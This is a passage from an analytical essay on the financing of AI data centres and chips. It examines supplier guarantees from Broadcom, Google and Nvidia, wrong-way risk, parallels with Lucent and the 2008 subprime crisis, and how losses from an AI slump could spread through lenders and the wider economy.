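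A fall of 50 per cent a year would be extreme for a popular Nvidia chip but is easier to imagine for TPUs. Google has mostly rented TPUs out through its own cloud, so they have fewer obvious second-hand buyers, and Google might be the only large one.

### What the backstop is worth

The A2 notes pay 5.75 per cent and the B notes 8.5 per cent. Broadcom's backing of the A2 notes explains only part of that 2.75-point difference, because the B notes are also repaid after the A2 notes, and investors would want extra interest for that even if Broadcom backed both.

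Epoch AI therefore calls the gap an upper bound. The real gap is somewhat wider because the B notes sold at a discount. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* reports that buyers paid 98 to 99 cents on the dollar. If the notes repay in equal yearly payments, the discount raises their yield to between 8.9 and 9.3 per cent and the gap to between 3.1 and 3.5 points. On $30 billion of debt, 3.5 points is about $1 billion in the first year, and less in later years as the debt is repaid.

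The upper bound holds for a small loan, but Broadcom's backstop may have been worth more for the whole deal because it allowed the deal to be so large. Investors agreed to lend $4.5 billion on Anthropic's own promise at about 9 per cent. They might have wanted much more interest to lend $34.5 billion that way, or refused.

The terms suggest that most lenders were relying on Broadcom. 张 reports that some bidders had not seen Anthropic's accounts because the company had not yet filed for its share sale. Few investors would lend billions to an unprofitable company on those terms without a guarantee from a stronger company.

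Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary of guaranteeing customers' debts in March, according to 张, but Nvidia was already supporting its customers and Broadcom risked losing sales. In June Tan called the deal the first of many. Apollo (2026) announced that the platform was meant for more than 20 gigawatts of computing. At the first deal's prices, that would require about $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would guarantee $600 billion of it if it backed the same share. Repayments would keep the amount outstanding at any one time lower, but no company of Broadcom's size could credibly guarantee anything close to that much.

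By October, Broadcom was involved in another large deal. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, also a Reuters report, describes a second vehicle that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. About $43.5 billion of the money is senior debt with Broadcom's support. Broadcom has not published the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of that debt it might owe. Moody's considered Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short time.

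### Google's promises on rent

Anthropic also needs buildings for its chips. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity at five sites, according to Epoch AI. Fluidstack will rent all five for Anthropic's use, and Google will cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

If the tenant at Lake Mariner misses rent, Google can either pay it and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes towards the debt of the developer, TeraWulf. In return for this guarantee, Google received the right to buy up to 14 per cent of TeraWulf, according to *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a survey of possible disputes by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

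Google's guarantee takes effect only when each lease begins, so lenders still bear the risk that TeraWulf finishes construction late or not at all. That probably helps explain why Lake Mariner's bonds pay 7.75 per cent, two percentage points more than the notes Broadcom backs. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects lawsuits over guarantees that fail to take effect when lenders need them, and a guarantee that starts only with the lease could easily lead to such a dispute.

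Google designs the chips, sells Anthropic cloud services and competes with it for customers. Its parent, Alphabet, owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic, according to 张. If Anthropic failed, Alphabet would lose money on its stake and its guarantees, though Google might win some of Anthropic's customers.

### Nvidia's promises

Nvidia's support for CoreWeave covers a different risk, that of too few customers. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, under a $6.3 billion deal that runs until early 2032. Nvidia could therefore have to pay even if no one defaults. The deal is small beside CoreWeave's $46.9 billion of debt, and comes to about $1 billion a year if CoreWeave uses it evenly.

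In August 2026, Nvidia made a much larger promise, for a campus that SB Energy, the SoftBank developer, plans in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts, down from the roughly $250 billion it had considered. In exchange, SB Energy will use only Nvidia chips in that part of the campus. Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

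The order of events after a default matters a great deal to Nvidia. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, sets it out from the regulatory filing:

1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy tries to rent the space to somebody else at the same price.
3. If it can't, it tries to sell.
4. Nvidia covers what is still missing, up to the cap.
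5. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia paid.

OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia is worth very little, because Nvidia pays only if OpenAI has already failed to meet its bills. Nvidia would then be one more creditor of a company in default.

Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes the company's support as covering defined portions of lease and power payments, plus a residual-value commitment. Dina says that Nvidia backs the value of the buildings and not OpenAI's rent. The distinction matters little to a lender, because if OpenAI stops paying and the next tenant pays less, Nvidia makes up some of the difference either way.

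Nvidia has good commercial reasons to take this risk. It estimates that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments, for about 12 to 16 gigawatts, are worth roughly $600 billion in Nvidia products up to 2030. At that rate, the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio would bring Nvidia $160 billion to $210 billion, and OpenAI would need new chips several times during a 20-year lease. The guarantee takes effect in phases as buildings open between 2028 and 2030, so a slump in 2027 might stop the campus before Nvidia owed anything.

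### Wrong-way risk

A guarantee protects a lender best when the guarantor's fortunes have nothing to do with the borrower's. Wrong-way risk is the opposite case, in which the events that cause a claim on the guarantee also weaken the guarantor. The chance that both fail is

P(lab fails) × P(guarantor fails, given that the lab has failed).

Suppose a lab has a 20 per cent chance of failing over five years, and its guarantor has a 5 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, there is a 1 per cent chance that both fail. But if the guarantor's chance of failing rises to 25 per cent when the lab fails, the chance that both fail is 5 per cent. The lender might have set its interest rate assuming 1 per cent.

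Hepp argues that Broadcom's guarantee, like those of bond insurers before the 2008 crisis, is weakest in the conditions that trigger it. Insurers such as MBIA, Ambac and ACA earned fees by promising to pay if a bond defaulted. They started with the bonds of American towns and states, which rarely default, then moved into mortgage-backed securities. When house prices fell nationwide, claims rose on many of these guarantees at once. Rating agencies then downgraded the insurers, and bonds that relied on their guarantees lost value.

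The comparison is right about the direction of the risk, but the insurers were far more exposed than Broadcom is. ACA, one of the smaller insurers, had about $425 million of capital to back some $69 billion of guarantees, so losses of less than 1 per cent could wipe it out. The insurers had little income apart from guaranteeing debts, whereas Broadcom sells software and many other chips and generated about $27 billion of free cash flow in its 2025 fiscal year.

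A rough stress test for Broadcom uses the bad column in the table above, where racks lose half their value every year and Anthropic stops paying after two years. Broadcom would pay about $10 billion on the first deal and, if the second repays its senior debt on the same schedule, about $12 billion more on that one. The total of about $22 billion would exceed the $19.6 billion of cash that Broadcom reported in May 2026, when it also owed $65 billion. But it would be less than Broadcom's 2025 free cash flow, so the company could probably borrow the money and survive.

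The $42 billion loan is a bigger risk to Broadcom than the guarantees. If Broadcom lent all of it and recovered nothing, its losses would reach about $64 billion, roughly doubling its debt. Anthropic has put some cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, which would reduce the loss, and Broadcom may find someone else to make the loan. S&P assessed only the first guarantee and called its effect on Broadcom's credit slightly negative.

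The guarantors also differ in how much of their income would survive an AI slump.

| Guarantor | Main promises | Income outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Rent behind $15.2 billion of debt at five sites, among others | Large, mostly advertising |
| Broadcom | Up to $29 billion on one deal, and support for $43.5 billion of senior debt on another | Software and other chips |
| Nvidia | Up to $105 billion in Ohio, and $6.3 billion for CoreWeave | About 7 per cent of revenue comes from outside data centres |

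Google's guarantee would lose least in a slump. Nvidia has the clearest wrong-way risk, but also by far the largest profits to absorb losses. It reported $115.8 billion of revenue in its latest quarter, and the news agency Xinhua put its net income at $65.3 billion. At that rate, Nvidia would earn the full $105 billion in less than two quarters.

Profits of that size would not last in a slump, when Nvidia would be selling fewer chips just as its guarantees came due. It also has other bills to pay. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, about two years of profit at the latest rate. Much of that presumably pays for components that Nvidia might not be able to sell as chips in a bad year.

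### Lucent and Nortel

Suppliers last financed so many of their customers during the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Makers of switches and optical equipment lent to new phone and internet companies, which used the money to buy that equipment. PIMCO says this brought sales forward and made demand look more durable than it was. Internet traffic kept growing, but the companies had built for growth that took much longer to arrive.

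Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion of credit by 2000. Accounts of the bust usually put the figure for Nortel, its Canadian rival, at about $3 billion. Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a wireless internet company that was one of its biggest borrowers. Lucent stopped lending to Winstar in early 2001, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy that April. Courts later made Lucent return about $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before it failed.

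Lucent lost about $16 billion in its 2001 fiscal year, mostly from falling sales, write-downs and the cost of shrinking the company. Bad loans to customers were only a small part of the loss. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Nortel filed for bankruptcy in 2009, after an accounting scandal and years of weak sales. Losing customers cost these suppliers far more than bad loans did, which is a good reason to expect trouble at Broadcom and Nvidia in an AI slump even if they never pay out on a guarantee.

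Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee in Ohio and Lucent's lending commitments each equal a little under a quarter of the company's annual revenue. But Lucent earned little more than $1 billion in 2000, so its commitments equaled six or seven years of profit, while Nvidia's guarantee equals less than half a year's profit. Nvidia is therefore a much stronger guarantor, at least at today's profits. However, its guarantee lasts 20 years, and Nvidia could weaken in that time, as Lucent did after being one of the most valuable companies in America in 1999.

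### Whether users can pay

The State of AI quotes Nvidia's reply to the charge of circular financing: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." The contract does require OpenAI to pay, but OpenAI does not yet earn enough to cover its bills. Unless that changes before the first buildings open, some of the rent will come from investors and lenders.

The reply is much stronger for Anthropic. Epoch AI points out that investors agreed to much of the financing when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion. By May 2026 it was above $47 billion, most of it from businesses, and this growth has made the lenders' original decision look cautious. The telecom start-ups that borrowed from Lucent never had revenue growth like this.

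Supplier financing also covers only part of the suppliers' sales. Broadcom's two vehicles for Anthropic raise $97.5 billion, while Broadcom forecasts about $345 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years. Even if all the money from the vehicles were spent in those two years, it would make up 28 per cent of that revenue. The rest would come from other buyers and from Anthropic's other purchases, some of which the $42 billion loan could fund.

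Nvidia is trying to reduce its share of the risk. *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (황, 2026) describes its August plan with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to attract more than $500 billion of outside capital. The firms would value the computing equipment themselves and would not rely on Nvidia to cover losses. If they lend on those terms, it will be good evidence that chips can support debt on their own. Nvidia signed the $105 billion Ohio guarantee in the same month, which suggests that its largest customers still needed more help than the plan offers.

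Lenders would therefore probably get their money back if one lab failed while demand for AI stayed strong. Broadcom, Google and Nvidia could each pay, and other customers would use the chips. Lenders are much less safe if OpenAI and Anthropic get into trouble in the same slump. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies". Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027, and Nvidia's biggest guarantee depends on OpenAI. A lender with one loan backed by Broadcom and another by Nvidia has two guarantors, but a slump in AI revenue could lead to claims on both.

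## Who would bear the losses, and whether they would spread

If a lab stopped paying its debts, and selling the chips and calling on the guarantors didn't cover them, lenders would bear the rest of the loss. The fifth premise of the subprime comparison is that these lenders would then have to sell other assets or stop lending, which would hurt borrowers outside AI. Whether they would have to depends mostly on how much they have borrowed themselves and how soon they must repay it.

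### How a loss grows

Suppose a lender tries to keep its assets at *L* times its own capital. If it loses *x* dollars, its capital falls by *x*, so its assets have to fall by

*L* × *x*.

The loss itself accounts for *x* of this. The lender gets rid of the rest by selling assets or by not making new loans as old ones are repaid. The table applies the formula to a loss of $100 billion.

| Who takes the loss | Assets per dollar of own capital | Further cut in assets |
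|---|---|---|
| Pension funds that have borrowed nothing | $1 | none |
| Private credit funds | about $2 | $100 billion |
| Large American banks today | about $12 | $1.1 trillion |
| Banks as indebted as Bear Stearns was in 2007 | about $33 | $3.2 trillion |

Real lenders react less mechanically. A bank with spare capital can let the ratio rise for a while or sell new shares, and a pension fund may panic and sell even though nothing forces it to. Still, the formula shows why a loss that one group of lenders can absorb in a bad year could be disastrous for another.

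### Who holds the debt

| Holder | Place in the order of repayment | Who can take money out | Short-term borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond mutual funds | Level with the borrower's other bondholders | Investors, on any day | Little |
| Insurers | Mostly senior, though some hold junior debt | Policyholders, usually at a penalty | Little |
| Pension funds and endowments | Senior notes, and shares in private credit funds | Almost nobody at short notice | Little, apart from derivatives |
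| Private credit funds | Often the first lenders to lose | Nobody until the fund closes, or a few per cent of investors each quarter | Mostly bank loans that last for years |
| Banks | Usually the first to be repaid | Depositors, often at any time | A lot |
| Hedge funds | Varies | Investors, after giving notice | A lot |

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI finance, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That figure covers big technology firms, data-centre developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit funds and electricity companies. Much of it is fairly safe, since Microsoft or a regulated utility would probably repay its loans even in an AI slump. Mason (2026), writing for S&P Global, explains that smaller banks are also involved through syndicated loans, in which many banks each lend part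 of a large sum.

Banks lend to private credit funds as well as alongside them. Suppose a fund has $100 million of loans, financed with $50 million from investors and $50 million from a bank, and 15 per cent of the loans are to AI and other technology companies. That share is about the average for direct lending funds, which lend straight to companies, according to BIS research reported by Fortune (2026). If the fund loses 40 per cent on those loans, it loses $6 million. Its investors lose 12 per cent of their money and the bank loses nothing. To restore its original ratio of debt to equity, though, the fund must shed another $6 million of loans, perhaps by refusing to refinance a borrower outside technology, such as a dental chain.

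The bank itself would lose money only if the fund's loans lost more than half their value. That large cushion is the main reason to think the banks would be all right.

When both companies and their investors borrow, there is less equity to absorb losses before they reach other lenders. ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount* quotes Tobias Adrian, head of the capital markets department at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), telling a conference in Portugal that "there's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors". Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and carries $80 million of debt, and a fund bought all the debt with $40 million of its own money and $40 million borrowed. If the data centre's value falls by 30 per cent and the owner defaults, the fund can recover $70 million. It loses $10 million, an eighth of the loan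 but a quarter of its own money.

Some private credit funds have already had trouble with withdrawals. Business development companies are American funds that lend to mid-sized companies, and many sell shares to ordinary savers. Those not traded on an exchange commonly cap withdrawals at 5 per cent of the fund's shares each quarter. If investors holding 15 per cent ask to withdraw, each gets about a third of their money and must wait for the rest. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve found that these funds were still limiting withdrawals and that more money was leaving than arriving (樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*). Fortune reports that some funds had been forced to sell assets.

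The withdrawal limits stop runs, as intended, but a fund that pays out 5 per cent every quarter still has little left for new loans.

Pension funds and insurers have much more time. A 45-year-old teacher, for example, can't withdraw her pension because of bad news about CoreWeave. The exception is a fund that has used derivatives to enlarge its holdings. British pension funds had done this with government bonds, and when bond prices fell in September 2022, they had to raise cash within days, until the Bank of England stepped in. Life insurers can also have high debt relative to their capital. According to 樊's account of the Federal Reserve's report, life insurers' leverage is high by historical standards, and hedge funds' leverage is the highest since the data began in 2013.

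### Hepp's stress test

Hepp's Chicago Booth article contains the only estimate of credit losses made specifically for an AI bust. He started from the roughly $1 trillion of debt he had counted and asked what would happen if investors sharply lowered their valuation of AI companies.

| Type of debt | Amount | What Hepp's analysis implies in a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds | $520 billion | Prices fall, but the companies keep paying |
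| Project and data-centre loans | $250 billion | Trouble if a tenant weakens or a loan needs replacing |
| Private credit | about $200 billion | The first permanent losses |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Small losses for senior holders |
| Loans to neoclouds against chips and other assets | $35 billion | Higher risk than the rest |

In his scenario, AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion and lenders lose $60 billion to $140 billion, about 1 per cent as much. He chose the share-price fall to illustrate a severe case, not as a forecast. Lenders lose far less than shareholders because a data centre with a financially sound tenant can keep paying its debt even while the tenant's shares collapse.

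Hepp expects the permanent losses to fall first on private credit funds and on vehicles set up to lend to AI infrastructure. They would then pass to the funds' investors, mainly pension plans and endowments, and to insurers owned by private equity firms. Because the loans seldom trade and the funds revalue them only occasionally, he thinks a bust might look like a long series of delayed projects, restructurings and disappointing valuations.

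The loss is 6 to 13 per cent of all the debt he counts. If the hyperscalers pay in full, the entire loss falls on the other $545 billion of debt, and the rate rises to between 11 and 26 per cent.

The top of the range, $140 billion, is also somewhat at odds with the claim that funds would absorb nearly all the losses. It equals 60 per cent of all the private credit and chip-backed lending on his map, so most of those loans would have to fail with poor recoveries for funds to lose that much. It seems more likely that some of the loss would reach the project loans, where banks are important lenders, though usually senior ones.

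In July 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that estimates of credit losses from subprime lending ran from $50 billion to $100 billion, which proved far too low. An early estimate of AI losses could be too low for similar reasons, since it has to assume how many borrowers will fail together and what their collateral will sell for. Hepp himself says the losses could grow as AI lending expands, and that nobody can reliably measure the guarantees suppliers have given.

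### What the central banks found

The ECB simulated a different shock in May 2026, which began with losses on private credit in general, then added losses on other risky loans to software companies, and ended with a fall in prices across markets. Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Losses May Hit Insurers More Than Banks, ECB Says* (2026) reports that European insurers and pension funds fared worse than banks. Insurers lost the most because they held larger and more junior stakes in private credit and owned shares that fell in the last stage.

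The ECB called the shock severe and the exercise illustrative. Its results match Hepp's on who would bear the losses, which is mildly reassuring because the two tests had different starting points. Even an insurer with no private credit would lose money in the last stage.

By November the ECB had counted more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter at eight companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic. That was more than the companies' recorded liabilities (Lichtenberg). The ECB does not think an AI correction would hit banks hard directly, but it worries about their links with investment funds and other non-banks, where it sees greater weaknesses. In a letter to members of the European Parliament that month, the ECB's president, Lagarde (2026), wrote that euro area exposure to AI debt was still low and that trouble would arrive mainly through falling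 share prices and market contagion.

The best evidence on whether American banks could cope comes from the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, which models a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 test, share prices fell by about 58 per cent, commercial property prices by 39 per cent and house prices by 30 per cent, while unemployment reached 10 per cent (Federal Reserve, *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*). The 32 banks lost $708 billion on loans in this scenario and their capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, but every bank stayed above its minimum (Global Finance, *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test*, 2026).

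A 5 per cent loss on the big banks' roughly $1 trillion exposure to AI finance would be $50 billion, about a fourteenth of the hypothetical losses they survived. Bad loans alone would therefore be very unlikely to make these banks fail in an AI bust.

But the test assumed that interest rates would fall in the recession, which would raise the value of the bonds that banks own. In late 2026 long-term rates were rising, and the Federal Reserve noted that banks still had large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets. If an AI bust came with persistent inflation, banks would gain less from falling rates than the test assumed.

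Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that the complexity of AI financing could make it harder for investors to tell who bears the losses (EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026)). In 2007, similar uncertainty made lenders pull back from everyone. The Bank of England is trying to reduce such uncertainty now. In December 2025 it began an exercise that asks banks, insurers and private-market funds how they would each react to the same downturn, so that it can see whether they would all try to sell to one another. It planned to publish the final results in early 2027.

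The BIS is the most pessimistic of these institutions. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) reports its warning that an AI investment bust could disrupt credit as much as the 2008 crisis did. This conflicts less with Hepp's $140 billion than it seems to, because the BIS is describing lenders who suddenly stop financing new projects, which they could do after fairly small losses. It also warns that a larger shock, from inflation or AI, could spread into a wider credit crunch. I find the BIS's mechanism plausible, but the comparison to 2008 seems too strong because the industry's lenders have mostly made multi-year loans.

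### The comparison with 2008

The clearest difference from the subprime crisis is in how the investment banks of 2007 were funded. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that by one measure they had as much as $40 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of less than 3 per cent in the value of those assets could have wiped them out. At the end of 2007, Bear Stearns was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight, which its lenders could refuse to renew on any day. It collapsed in March 2008.

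| | Subprime, 2007 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt outstanding | About $1.3 trillion of mortgages | More than $1.1 trillion of public debt, plus private loans |
| As a share of a year's American output | About 9 per cent | 3 to 4 per cent, before private loans |
| Who owes it | Millions of households | Mostly a small number of companies |
| Banks' capital | Very thin at the investment banks | Near record levels |
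| How lenders fund themselves | Much of it overnight or for a few weeks | Mostly for years, apart from banks and hedge funds |
| Securities built on the loans | Nearly $700 billion of collateralised debt obligations issued from 2003 to 2007 | About $57 billion of securitised data-centre debt issued since 2021 |

The $1.1 trillion in the first row comes from the Federal Reserve's November report, as 樊 describes it, and leaves out private credit. AI debt is now roughly as large in dollars as subprime debt was, which weakens the optimists' case more than many of them seem to realise. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand* argues that a broad financial crisis is unlikely because the AI boom has been mostly equity-financed, but that was more true in 2024 than it is in 2026.

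Subprime losses also multiplied in a way that AI losses so far can't. Banks pooled mortgages into bonds, pooled the riskier slices of those bonds into collateralised debt obligations, and sold further securities that were bets on the same slices. One household's default could therefore cause losses for several sets of investors. Most data-centre securities have one layer between investors and the rent that pays them.

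Households are in better shape as well. American household debt is below its long-run median relative to output, according to the Federal Reserve. In the subprime crisis, the people losing their homes were also the people whose spending kept shops open. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) concludes that household debt is not the main way an AI bust would spread, and points instead to share prices, corporate investment, data-centre loans and the valuations of private companies.

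AI lending compares badly with subprime in one respect, because a data centre usually has one big tenant, while a pool of five thousand mortgages had five thousand borrowers. Those borrowers did, however, all turn out to depend on house prices.

### Banks that sell their loans

Many subprime lenders sold their mortgages within weeks, so they had little reason to care whether the borrower could pay. Data-centre lenders can now sell their loans too. The Structured Finance Association's *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem* (2026) explains that developers usually borrow from banks to build, and investors buy securities backed by the rent once the data centre is open and leased. Single-tenant AI campuses have mostly relied on corporate bonds instead, often issued before construction is finished.

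The market for data-centre securities is small but growing. CREFC, a trade body for commercial property lenders, counts about $26 billion of American data-centre securities in 2025, close to KBRA's (2026) figure of $27 billion, and reports forecasts of $30 billion to $40 billion a year for 2026 and 2027. By comparison, banks sold well over $400 billion of subprime mortgage securities in 2006.

Gete and Mercader (2026), in *Datacenter Mortgages and Originate-to-Distribute*, tested whether selling loans leads to careless lending. They matched records of about 1,850 American data centres with their mortgages and found 550 with debt, about $113 billion in all. Then they scored each bank on how much its business looked like selling loans:

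score = −*z*(loans) + *z*(trading assets) + *z*(repo assets)

Each *z* measures how far the bank's share of that asset is from the average bank's. Repo assets are very short-term loans secured by bonds. Banks that hold few loans and trade a lot get high scores, and Gete and Mercader classify the top fifth as the most likely to sell.

Data centres financed by that group carried about 3.5 times as much debt as other data centres, both per square foot and relative to rent. The comparison adjusts for floor area, type of tenancy, property tax, state and the year of the loan. The gap remained when Gete and Mercader looked only at loans on single properties. Banks in the group also accounted for most of the lending by value.

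A gap of 3.5 times is very large, and I doubt that carelessness explains all of it. The score identifies banks with big trading businesses, which are also the banks that can lend billions for the largest and most modern sites. Those sites use far more power per square foot. A hall that uses five times as much electricity per square foot costs much more to build and can support much more debt, but the main comparison adjusts for floor area and not for power. The score also describes the bank, not the loan, so it can't show whether the bank sold a particular loan.

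The study also found that 38.7 per cent of the indebted properties had more debt than their collateral was worth. It valued each property by its tax assessment, by the rent on the bare building and by its land, and used the highest of the three. This method is deliberately cautious, and a working data centre with its power and cooling equipment might well sell for more. But that equipment ages quickly and is expensive to remove, so a cautious value may be about right for a lender who has to sell in a bad year.

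Defaults would settle the question, but data centres have performed well so far, so nobody can yet run the test that Keys and colleagues applied to subprime mortgages in 2010. They found that loans which were easier to securitise defaulted 10 to 25 per cent more often than similar loans which were harder to securitise. Gete and Mercader describe their paper as preliminary, and it is best read as a good reason to investigate further.

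Sellers of data-centre securities can now apparently keep none of the risk, unless buyers insist. In July 2026 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, confirmed that these securities fall outside one legal definition of an asset-backed security (Alston & Bird (2026)). After 2008 Congress required sellers of asset-backed securities to keep some of the risk, normally 5 per cent, and that rule uses the same definition. Keeping a share of the risk gives the seller some interest in whether the tenant pays.

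### Separate holdings, same tenants

Diversification protects an investor from bad luck with one borrower. Suppose a pension fund holds five data-centre loans, each with a 4 per cent chance of default. If the five risks are independent, the chance that three or more loans default is about 1 in 1,700. If all five data centres have the same tenant and the loans default only when it fails, the chance is 1 in 25. The average loss is the same in both cases, so comparing expected returns would not show the difference in risk.

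This is harder to see in real portfolios than in the example. Hepp imagines an institution that owns a hyperscaler's shares, a data-centre fund, a private credit fund that lends to neoclouds, and a stake in an insurer that holds infrastructure debt. The institution files them under four headings, but all four depend on demand for AI computing and on the same few customers.

CoreWeave depended on Microsoft to keep renting its chips, and so did the Canadian pensioners and Americans with retirement accounts whose money was lent to CoreWeave. Schmedders lists funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and the investment firm Carlyle among the lenders in a $7.5 billion financing, along with CDPQ, which manages pension money in Quebec. A Fidelity mutual fund held about $40 million of CoreWeave's bonds in August 2026, more than 1.6 per cent of its portfolio. The effect on either group of savers would have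 been small. If the fund's CoreWeave bonds had fallen by 26 per cent, as CoreWeave's April bonds had by late November, the fund would have lost about 0.4 per cent of its value.

Large holders can be more exposed. Schmedders reports that PIMCO's funds bought about $18 billion of a Meta data centre's debt in 2025 and $10 billion of an Oracle data centre's debt in April 2026. By late October PIMCO had sold about half of each, roughly $14 billion altogether, at a profit. Bond prices then fell as companies kept issuing new debt.

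PIMCO may simply have been taking a profit, and it kept the other half. The sale also suggests that these bonds can be traded in large amounts when buyers are calm. But the risk stayed in the financial system, because someone else now owns the $14 billion of bonds. In a slump, a sale that size would face the same shortage of buyers as a sale of used chips, and it would lower the price of everyone else's bonds, including those of investors who could wait to sell.

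Private credit funds have a partial hedge. By the end of 2025 they had lent more than $500 billion to software companies, according to Hepp, and many investors worry that AI will take those companies' customers. If AI succeeds, the software loans suffer while the data-centre loans do well, and the reverse happens if it disappoints. But a very good free model could hurt both kinds of loan by damaging software companies and reducing what people pay for computing. In July 2026 a Chinese lab released a free model that came close to the leading American systems.

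### Share prices and investment

An AI bust may reach people who have never lent to a data centre mainly through falling share prices rather than defaults. Economists often estimate that households spend about 3 cents a year less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A loss of Hepp's $10 trillion to $14 trillion would therefore cut spending by $300 billion to $420 billion a year, or about 1 per cent of American output if Americans owned all the shares. Foreigners own some of them, so part of the damage would fall abroad. By the same estimate, the $4.2 trillion that AI suppliers' shares had already lost by mid-November would cut annual spending by about $125 billion.

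Investment could also fall. If Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta cut their planned $740 billion of capital spending by a third, suppliers would lose almost $250 billion a year in orders. Many of those orders are for chips made in Asia, so Taiwan and South Korea would share the loss with American builders and electricians.

Together, these come to between $550 billion and $670 billion a year, against a one-off credit loss of $60 billion to $140 billion. The sum is rough, and spending and credit losses are different things. But even if the household effect were half as large, it would exceed the top of Hepp's range for credit losses. It also doesn't depend on defaults, failed guarantees or forced sales by lenders.

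Share prices could fall a long way if expectations change. Lagarde notes that analysts expected earnings per share in the technology part of the S&P 500 to grow by about 45 per cent a year for the next three to five years. At that rate they would triple in three years. If they only doubled, that would be a serious disappointment, even though it would be an excellent result in almost any other industry.

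Credit losses may matter more than their size suggests because of the formula at the start. A dollar lost by a heavily indebted lender can remove many dollars of lending, while a dollar lost by a shareholder with no debt reduces spending by a few cents a year. If highly indebted institutions turned out to hold most of the AI losses, the cut in lending could do more damage than the cut in shareholders' spending. Hedge funds and some life insurers are the institutions to examine, but the public knows much less about their AI holdings than about the banks'.

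Shareholders who have not borrowed can lose a great deal without passing the losses on to lenders. Slok (2026), the chief economist of Apollo, reports that AI start-ups had received $220 billion of venture capital in the year to date, against $33 billion for all other start-ups. Apollo arranges AI loans, so he has an interest in the boom, but the figure is still reassuring. If half of that money were lost, the investors would be $110 billion poorer, but no lender would need to call in a loan as long as they had not borrowed to invest.

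Central banks could soften the fall in spending by cutting interest rates, as the Federal Reserve did when it cut its rate from 5.25 per cent to almost zero in the fifteen months after September 2007. In 2026, however, central banks were raising rates because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had pushed up energy prices and inflation. An AI slump would reduce inflation and make cuts easier, but if oil were still expensive, the cuts might come later and be smaller than borrowers had hoped.

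## What a slowdown in AI revenue would set off

Falling share prices and cancelled orders could hurt the economy even if every borrower paid on time. A reset would also require missed payments, which would most likely begin at a lab whose revenue grew too slowly. The hypothetical lab whose revenue grew by 50 per cent a year, when it needed 80, was $15 billion short in the first year and $37.5 billion short in the second. By then it owed its suppliers $150 billion, so it could pay them only 75 cents on the dollar.

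### From one lab's shortfall to the next borrower

The lab would start by selling shares. Investors will fill a gap if they expect the lab, once it has the money, to be worth more than the gap. If they expect it to be worth $500 billion, $15 billion buys 3 per cent of it and existing shareholders lose little. If slower growth has cut that value to $250 billion by the second year, raising $37.5 billion means selling 15 per cent of the company, which is painful but possible. If investors thought the funded lab would be worth only $30 billion, they would not invest at any price, because even owning all of it would not repay them. The lab's ability to raise money therefore depends more on what investors expect of later years than on the size of the gap.

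If investors refuse, the lab has to ask its suppliers to accept the 75 cents. Suppliers would have no reason to agree in a shortage, but they probably would if a glut had pushed the market rent down to 60 cents. By then the suppliers' lenders would also have weaker collateral.

Suppose one supplier is a neocloud that sells the lab $10 billion of capacity a year through a subsidiary. Each year the subsidiary pays $2 billion in rent, $1.2 billion for electricity and staff, and $5 billion on the loan that bought the chips. Loan agreements often include a payment test, which sets a minimum ratio of the cash available for debt payments to the payments due. Here the minimum is 1.15.

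| Share of the bill the lab pays | Cash left for the loan | Ratio to the $5 billion due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | $6.8 billion | 1.36 | The parent company receives the spare cash |
| 90 per cent | $5.8 billion | 1.16 | The loan only just passes the test |
| 85 per cent | $5.3 billion | 1.06 | The loan fails the test, but the lenders still get paid |
| 75 per cent | $4.3 billion | 0.86 | The subsidiary is $0.7 billion short |

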